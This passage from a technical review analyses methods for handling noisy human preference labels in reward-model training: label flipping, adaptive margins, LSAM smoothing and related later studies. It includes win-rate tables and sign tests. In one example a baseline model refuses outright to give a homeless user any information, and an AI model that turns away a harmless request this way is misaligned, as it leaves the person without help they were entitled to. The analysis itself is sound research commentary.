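| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| −5.86 | 0.27 | 0.001 | −0.73 |

On the strong pair, LSAM pushes the scores apart a little less than the ordinary loss does, whereas the margin pushes three times as hard. On the tie, LSAM brings the scores back together. On the study pair, LSAM acts almost exactly like flipping the label, because the soft label is 0.003.

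Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of both d and μ̂ and leaves the LSAM loss unchanged, a property that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. The worker's label therefore affects the final reward model only through its small influence on the ten models that produced μ̂.

This explains why LSAM should resist overfitting. Every pair has a finite target, and no single mistaken label can move the model away from it. But it also makes the quality of the ensemble more important than in any of the other methods. LSAM passes on any error that all ten models share, such as overrating long replies, and the labels of workers who chose the short answer have no further effect, whereas they still have some effect with the plain margin.

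### Tests on near-ties and on the strongest pairs

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on separate tenths of HH-RLHF. For near-ties, they used the pairs between 30% and 40% in the ranking by preference strength. On these pairs, smoothing had almost no effect on validation accuracy, while the margin improved it slightly. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for adding the margin to all data.

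Wang and colleagues set α to 0.7, which gives every pair a target gap of 0.85 if α is the weight on the stated label. Smoothing all pairs equally changes the size of the gaps much more than their direction, and accuracy depends only on direction, so the failure of smoothing is unsurprising.

The gain from the margin is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues reason that the margin helps the model tell similar responses apart, but it is smallest on those pairs. If μ̂ is 0.2 and the two responses have equal scores, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. The curves for this test all lie in the low to middle 50s, so a slight improvement could easily be variation between runs.

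On the strongest tenth of pairs, where the ordinary loss overfits, the margin alone helped a little. Smoothing with α = 0.8 slowed the fall in training loss and helped early on, but Wang and colleagues note that accuracy declined later. Combining the margin with smoothing worked best, both in the report's version and as LSAM. They attribute this to the combination curbing overfitting while preserving the differences between pairs. This is plausible because smoothing at 0.8 gives every pair the same target gap of 1.39, while LSAM gives a larger target to a pair with μ̂ = 9 than to one with μ̂ = 4.

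LSAM also outperformed smoothing alone and the margin alone on the lowest tenth after its labels were flipped. Flipping did not affect LSAM as long as μ̂ also changed sign, because LSAM does not depend on the label's direction.

These comparisons give the margin and LSAM an unfair advantage, because the ten models that supply μ̂ were trained on the whole training set. A baseline trained on one tenth of the data learns only from that tenth, while a model trained with μ̂ also receives, through its margins or targets, some of what the ensemble learned from the other nine tenths. A fairer test would compute μ̂ from reward models trained on the same tenth. The runs on the full dataset avoid this problem, and Wang and colleagues found that the margin improved accuracy there too.

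### Does a margin almost always help?

In January 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote that the adaptive margin "almost always benefits all preference data". By November they had dropped the word "almost". Meta, where the idea started, kept Llama 2's training objective for the Llama 3 reward model but removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the removal to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures.

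This does not contradict a gain on HH-RLHF. Meta had collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 alone, roughly eight times as many as HH-RLHF contains, and extra information about preference strength is less useful when there is more data. Meta still collected strength ratings for Llama 3 but used them as a filter. Annotators rated each preference on four levels, and the developers trained only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". This filtering also makes a margin less useful, since only two of the four levels remain to be distinguished.

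Practice elsewhere is mixed. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reducing ratings to chosen and rejected as the most common approach, and says that using preference magnitude "has not converged as a standard practice". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists a margin as a common extension of the reward model loss, but it uses the same margin for every pair, regardless of how strongly one response is preferred.

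In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) derive the margin from the model's own scores, without ratings or an ensemble. They use the mean score gap of the current batch of 128 pairs as the margin for every pair whose own gap is below that mean. The other pairs keep the ordinary loss. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, which supports the claim that margins help broadly, but the gains varied widely. On HH-RLHF, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, went from 58.9% to 65.2%, while a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model went from 71.7% to 72.0%. On the other five datasets, the Llama model gained between 0.15 and 0.72 points. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off as models grow.

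They also suggest that margins reduce the effect of noisy labels, but their design should increase it. Suppose the batch mean is 1 and a mislabelled pair has a gap of −2. The pair is below the mean, so it receives a margin of 1, which raises the push towards the wrong label from 0.88 to 0.95. Wang's negative margin would weaken this push.

**Margins from careful human ratings.** The cleanest comparison is in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). Three to five people rated most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings and dropped pairs on which the raters disagreed widely or had no overall preference. This left about 7,100 pairs, each with a preference strength m of 1, 2 or 3. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B with the ordinary loss, the margin loss −log σ(d − m), and a scaled loss, −m log σ(d). The scaled loss counts a strong preference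 up to three times without requiring a particular gap in reward.

| Starting point | Ordinary loss | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model, first trained to predict helpfulness scores | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The numbers are overall accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. From the plain starting point, the margin raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8%, leaving the overall score unchanged. The scaled loss used the same ratings and did better in both rows, so strength ratings can be valuable even where a margin is a poor way to use them. The two losses treat pairs that the model already ranks well differently. At a gap of 4 with m = 3, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27 for the margin loss and only 0.05 for the scaled loss.

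The scaled loss depends more on correct labels, though. On a mislabelled pair with m = 3 and a gap of −2, its push towards the wrong label is 2.64, against 0.99 for the margin loss. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had already removed the most doubtful pairs, so their result may not hold on a dataset like HH-RLHF.

People find it hard to put a number on how much they prefer something. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* instead asks annotators which of two preferences is stronger. If "A over B" is stronger than "C over D", the model's current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. The method treats that gap as fixed when updating the model, because training could otherwise lower the loss by ranking D above C. It also sets negative margins to zero and caps large ones at a chosen maximum.

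The main experiment applied this method to DPO with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback's numerical scores, and there were twice as many comparisons as preference pairs. When every pair was the stronger one in the same number of comparisons, test accuracy was about 8 points higher than with the best alternative. The alternatives included a fixed margin, NVIDIA's scaled loss and margins equal to the true score differences, so exactness is evidently not all that makes a source of margins better.

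But most of that gain came from weak preferences, and accuracy on strong ones fell. When the comparisons were drawn at random, so that strong preferences appeared more often, test accuracy was lower, but the predicted gaps tracked the true ones better and the overall RewardBench score was the highest of any variant. According to the paper, higher accuracy on weak preferences can also come with worse generated text. In Llama 2's test, by contrast, the larger margins helped on clear pairs and slightly hurt on near-ties. Whether a margin helps therefore depends partly on which pairs the evaluation counts.

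None of these alternatives tests the distinctive feature of Wang's method, a negative margin for suspicious pairs. Llama 2 and NVIDIA used margins that are never negative, the preference-over-preference method removes negative ones, and Qin's margin pushes harder on pairs the model doubts. Wang's gains may come from larger gaps on strong pairs or from weaker pushes on suspicious ones. Retraining with every negative μ̂ set to zero would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues report no such run.

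## Measured effects on reward model accuracy and on PPO training

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on full datasets by training a reward model with each method, then using that reward model to train a language model with PPO. For dialogue, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 96,000 ShareGPT conversations and trained the reward models on HH-RLHF. For summarization, they fine-tuned the same model on 123,169 Reddit posts with human-written summaries and trained the reward models on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. The baseline reward model used the ordinary loss and unedited labels.

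### Accuracy on three sets of labels

A validation set taken from HH-RLHF has the same kinds of labelling errors as the training set, so a reward model that learns those errors is marked correct when it repeats them. Wang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy against the crowd workers' labels, against GPT-4's labels, and on only the pairs where the two sets of labels agree.

Wang and colleagues show the results only as curves. Accuracy ranges from roughly 66% to 71% on the workers' labels, 66% to 70% on GPT-4's labels, and 78% to 82% on the pairs where the two agree. The baseline peaks at around step 4,500 and then falls on all three sets. The model trained with only the margin follows the same pattern but falls less. The three denoised models (flipping, flipping with the margin, and LSAM) stay stable on all three sets.

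On the workers' labels, the baseline peaks higher than any of the denoised models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the baseline fitting noise, since it has no such lead on the other two sets.

Some arithmetic shows where the lead comes from. Let a be the share of pairs on which GPT-4 and the workers agree, and A a model's accuracy on those pairs. If the model sides with the workers on a share b of the disputed pairs, it sides with GPT-4 on the other 1 − b. Its two accuracies are then

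workers' labels: aA + (1 − a)b
GPT-4's labels: aA + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Their sum is 1 − a + 2aA. Mid-range values (68.5%, 68% and 80%) give a ≈ 0.6, so the agreed set leaves out about 40% of the pairs. Many of these are probably close calls, which would explain why accuracy is so much higher on the agreed pairs.

If a model leads on the workers' labels but not on the agreed pairs, its lead must come from the disputed pairs. Whether that counts as fitting noise depends on how much one trusts GPT-4 over the workers. The agreed pairs are the fairest test because they don't require choosing between the two. On these pairs, the denoised models' main advantage is that they avoid the later fall.

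For summarization, Wang and colleagues used only the original labels. All the curves lie between about 72% and 74%, and the baseline again declines late in training.

### The decline comes after the first pass

With 32 pairs per batch, one pass through the 151,000 training pairs of HH-RLHF takes about 4,700 steps, so the baseline peaks just before the end of the first pass. Nearly all of its decline comes when it is trained on the same pairs again.

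Wang and colleagues trained reward models for two or three passes to observe overfitting, but for PPO they always used the model from the end of the first pass. They fixed this point in advance because choosing by validation accuracy could favour a model that had learned the noise. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that the baseline used for PPO was close to its best, so the later fall in accuracy can't explain any difference between the language models. A developer who stops after one pass avoids most of that fall without changing any labels.

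### PPO without a penalty

PPO usually penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Wang and colleagues removed this penalty from all these runs to make differences between the reward models easier to see.

On HH-RLHF, KL divergence rose steadily with the three denoised reward models, but rose sharply and erratically late in training with the baseline and margin models. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next word, also fluctuated late in the baseline and margin runs. The fluctuations were small, since the perplexity scale in the Findings paper runs only from 1.008 to 1.016.

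The most informative comparison is between the margin alone and the margin with flipping. The two methods differ only in how they treat the lowest tenth of the pairs, but only the first produced the sharp rise. This suggests that the labels in that tenth contributed to the instability. The evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues show one run per method. On the summarization data, divergence and perplexity fluctuated very little with any reward model, which they attribute to the simplicity of the task.

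Removing the penalty also puts the baseline at a disadvantage in later comparisons. Developers use the penalty to prevent this kind of drift, so denoising may help less when the penalty is in place. Wang and colleagues report no runs of these methods with it.

### Win rates against ordinary RLHF

GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's replies with those of a model trained with the baseline reward model. Each cell gives wins, ties and losses on 100 prompts.

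| Measure | Margin | Flipping | Flipping and margin | LSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 22 / 72 / 6 | 66 / 24 / 10 | 59 / 35 / 6 | 69 / 24 / 7 |
| Helpfulness | 21 / 58 / 21 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
| Reddit summaries | 65 / 10 / 25 | 53 / 5 / 42 | 67 / 8 / 25 | 64 / 8 / 28 |
| News summaries | 49 / 15 / 36 | 53 / 12 / 35 | 52 / 14 / 34 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

A sign test shows which of these results could easily be due to chance. It ignores ties and calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For LSAM's 24 wins and 16 losses on helpfulness, that probability (the p-value) is about 0.27. Even the best helpfulness result, 28 wins and 16 losses, has a p-value of about 0.10, so none of the methods clearly made the model more helpful.

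All three denoised models' harmlessness gains are far too large to be chance. The margin won on 22 prompts and lost on 6, which is also unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but it tied on the other 72. On Reddit summaries, the three methods that use the margin won clearly, but flipping alone did not (p = 0.3). On news summaries, which differ from the training data, only LSAM's lead is clear (p below 0.01).

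Flipping therefore seems to account for most of the harmlessness gain, and the margin for most of the gain on Reddit summaries. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the summarization data being less noisy, which leaves less for flipping to correct. LSAM won 69 harmlessness comparisons, while flipping won 66. On Reddit summaries, LSAM won 64 and the margin won 65. These results give little reason to prefer LSAM to the simpler method on either task, though Wang and colleagues did not compare the methods directly with each other.

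The "harmlessness" row also measures more than safety. The prompts come from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, but GPT-4 was told to choose the more helpful and more harmless reply, just as it was for the helpfulness prompts. In one example, a homeless user wants to live in a Walmart. The baseline replies that it cannot provide any information. A model trained with the January report's "Soft Label + Margin" method advises against it and suggests local organisations that could help find shelter. Neither reply is dangerous, but the second is much more useful. Some of the harmlessness wins may therefore reflect more helpful refusals rather than fewer harmful answers.

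All four methods also beat the fine-tuned model used before PPO. LSAM won 79 harmlessness comparisons and lost 3, and every method won at least 90 comparisons on news summaries. Wang and colleagues don't report how ordinary RLHF did against the same model, so it is unclear how much of this improvement PPO would have produced without these methods.

### General benchmarks and longer answers

Wang and colleagues also tested the HH-RLHF methods on MT-bench and Arena-Hard, two sets of challenging open-ended questions for which AI judges assess the answers. The win-rate columns use ordinary RLHF as the reference, so it scores 50 by definition.

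| Method | MT-bench score | MT-bench win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Average tokens, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 5.82 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 338 |
| Flipping | 6.22 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 364 |
| Margin | 6.11 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 356 |
| Flipping and margin | 6.27 | 55.3 | 52.0 | 366 |
| LSAM | 6.32 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 386 |

Every method improved on the baseline. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals are roughly ±1 point, so flipping and LSAM are effectively tied. Adding the margin to flipping lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by about three points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the margin always helps.

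The answers also got longer, by up to 14%, and AI judges often favour longer answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, since flipping with and without the margin gave answers of almost the same length but different win rates. Wang and colleagues don't report a length-adjusted score, which would show how much length matters.

GPT-4 labelled two of the three validation sets and GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies, so a bias towards long answers in these models could raise both the accuracy figures and the win rates. The reward models were not trained on GPT-4's labels, however, which rules out the most direct kind of circularity.

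GPT-4's 91% agreement with human annotators is one reason to trust its overall verdicts. Another is that GPT-4 and human judges both favored MetaRM, a separate method in the January report for unfamiliar text, over ordinary PPO. On harmlessness, GPT-4 gave MetaRM 54 wins and 15 losses, and people gave it 58 and 18. On helpfulness, GPT-4 gave it 65 wins and 5 losses, and people gave it 67 and 5. On summaries, GPT-4 gave it 62 wins and 31 losses, and people gave it 54 and 27. Human judges would probably have reached similar overall conclusions about flipping and the margin, but neither paper includes human counts for those methods.

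Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a 7-billion-parameter model and that their evaluation "may not be stringent".

### Noisy labels or extreme scores

Another explanation for why reward models fail on new text doesn't involve wrong labels. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem mainly to the spread of hidden-state norms. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a text inside the network, and its norm is its length as a vector. The reward model's last layer multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights to produce a score. Training can therefore widen a score gap just by making some hidden states longer, and a new text with an unusually long hidden state may then get an extreme score whatever its quality.

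Hong and colleagues counter this with a penalty that discourages extreme scores by pulling the scores in each training batch towards a sum of zero, without changing any labels. A language model trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model of this kind wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark with an AI judge. Wang's methods also raised win rates, but they made answers longer.

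Consistent with this account, Wang observed that the baseline's scores rose between about steps 5,000 and 10,000 while the gap between chosen and rejected responses barely changed. The ordinary loss allows this because it depends only on gaps. Flipping labels doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores either, but a penalty on their sum would directly oppose such a rise.

Other results suggest that wrong labels also contribute to the instability. Label flipping does not limit the score gaps, and it drove the reward model's probabilities close to 0 or 1 sooner than the baseline did, yet PPO remained stable. If large gaps alone caused the instability, flipping should have made it worse. Both explanations could be true, since wrong labels may help push scores to extremes. Training a reward model on unedited labels with the sum-to-zero penalty, then running Wang's PPO test, would help to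 distinguish them.

### Binghai Wang's later work

Binghai Wang later took a different approach to noisy preferences as an intern with Alibaba's Qwen team. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They used the ordinary loss, with no flipping, smoothing or margin, and trained on each pair only once.

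With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers. Larger models also improved on questions with checkable answers. On subjective preferences, however, more data brought no consistent gain. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason, because the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while many human and AI judges still rewarded both. Adjusting for style made the advantage of larger models clearer, but more data still didn't help. They conclude that progress on subjective preferences depends more on better annotation than on more data.

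*WorldPM* also gives a reason to worry about the ensemble used to measure preference strength. Early in training, a model matched the votes on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly with more training data. Wang's ten reward models were each trained on only about 150,000 pairs, so they may all have overrated long replies, and flipping labels would then have passed that bias on. The longer answers on Arena-Hard are consistent with this, although the two studies used different data and models.

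The Qwen team initially assumed that forum votes were noisy and tried to clean them. They used an existing reward model to remove pairs in which the chosen answer scored below the rejected one, much like removing pairs with negative preference strength. On RewardBench, this raised accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% for a model trained on Quora data, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for one trained on data from StackExchange, which has stricter quality control.

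Wang and colleagues then trained models on the StackExchange pairs the filter had removed. Those trained on the most strongly rejected pairs scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so reversing their choices would give 84.2%, about the same as training on the pairs the filter kept. In 2024, they had interpreted a similar pattern in HH-RLHF as evidence of incorrect labels. In *WorldPM*, they conclude that the filter mainly selects pairs that agree with the scoring model, and that apparent contradictions in the votes may be genuine human preferences. This is a serious objection to the earlier interpretation, though the large gain on Quora shows that filtering can still help when the data is poor.

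They also tested whether stronger preferences, measured by the difference in votes, make better training data, and the result depended on the benchmark. Training on pairs separated by at least 11 votes gave higher accuracy than training on pairs separated by one or two on RewardBench (85.2% against 79.9%), but lower accuracy on RM-Bench (71.1% against 75.2%).

Binghai Wang is also first author of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The paper measured how many of the reasons given by human experts also appeared in a model's explanation. In one example, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the advertisement that the expert preferred. The expert's four reasons included a missing product name and a broken length limit. o3 found three, while o3-mini found none and relied instead on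 features such as emojis and formatting.

The team then trained two reward models, rewarding one only for correct choices and the other for correct choices backed by the experts' reasons. During training, the two matched the human choices almost equally often, but a language model trained with the second scored 69.1% on creative writing in Arena Hard v2, against 62.0% with the first. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore have quite different effects on the language models they train, so the 2024 accuracy curves are limited evidence of the value of flipping, smoothing or margins.
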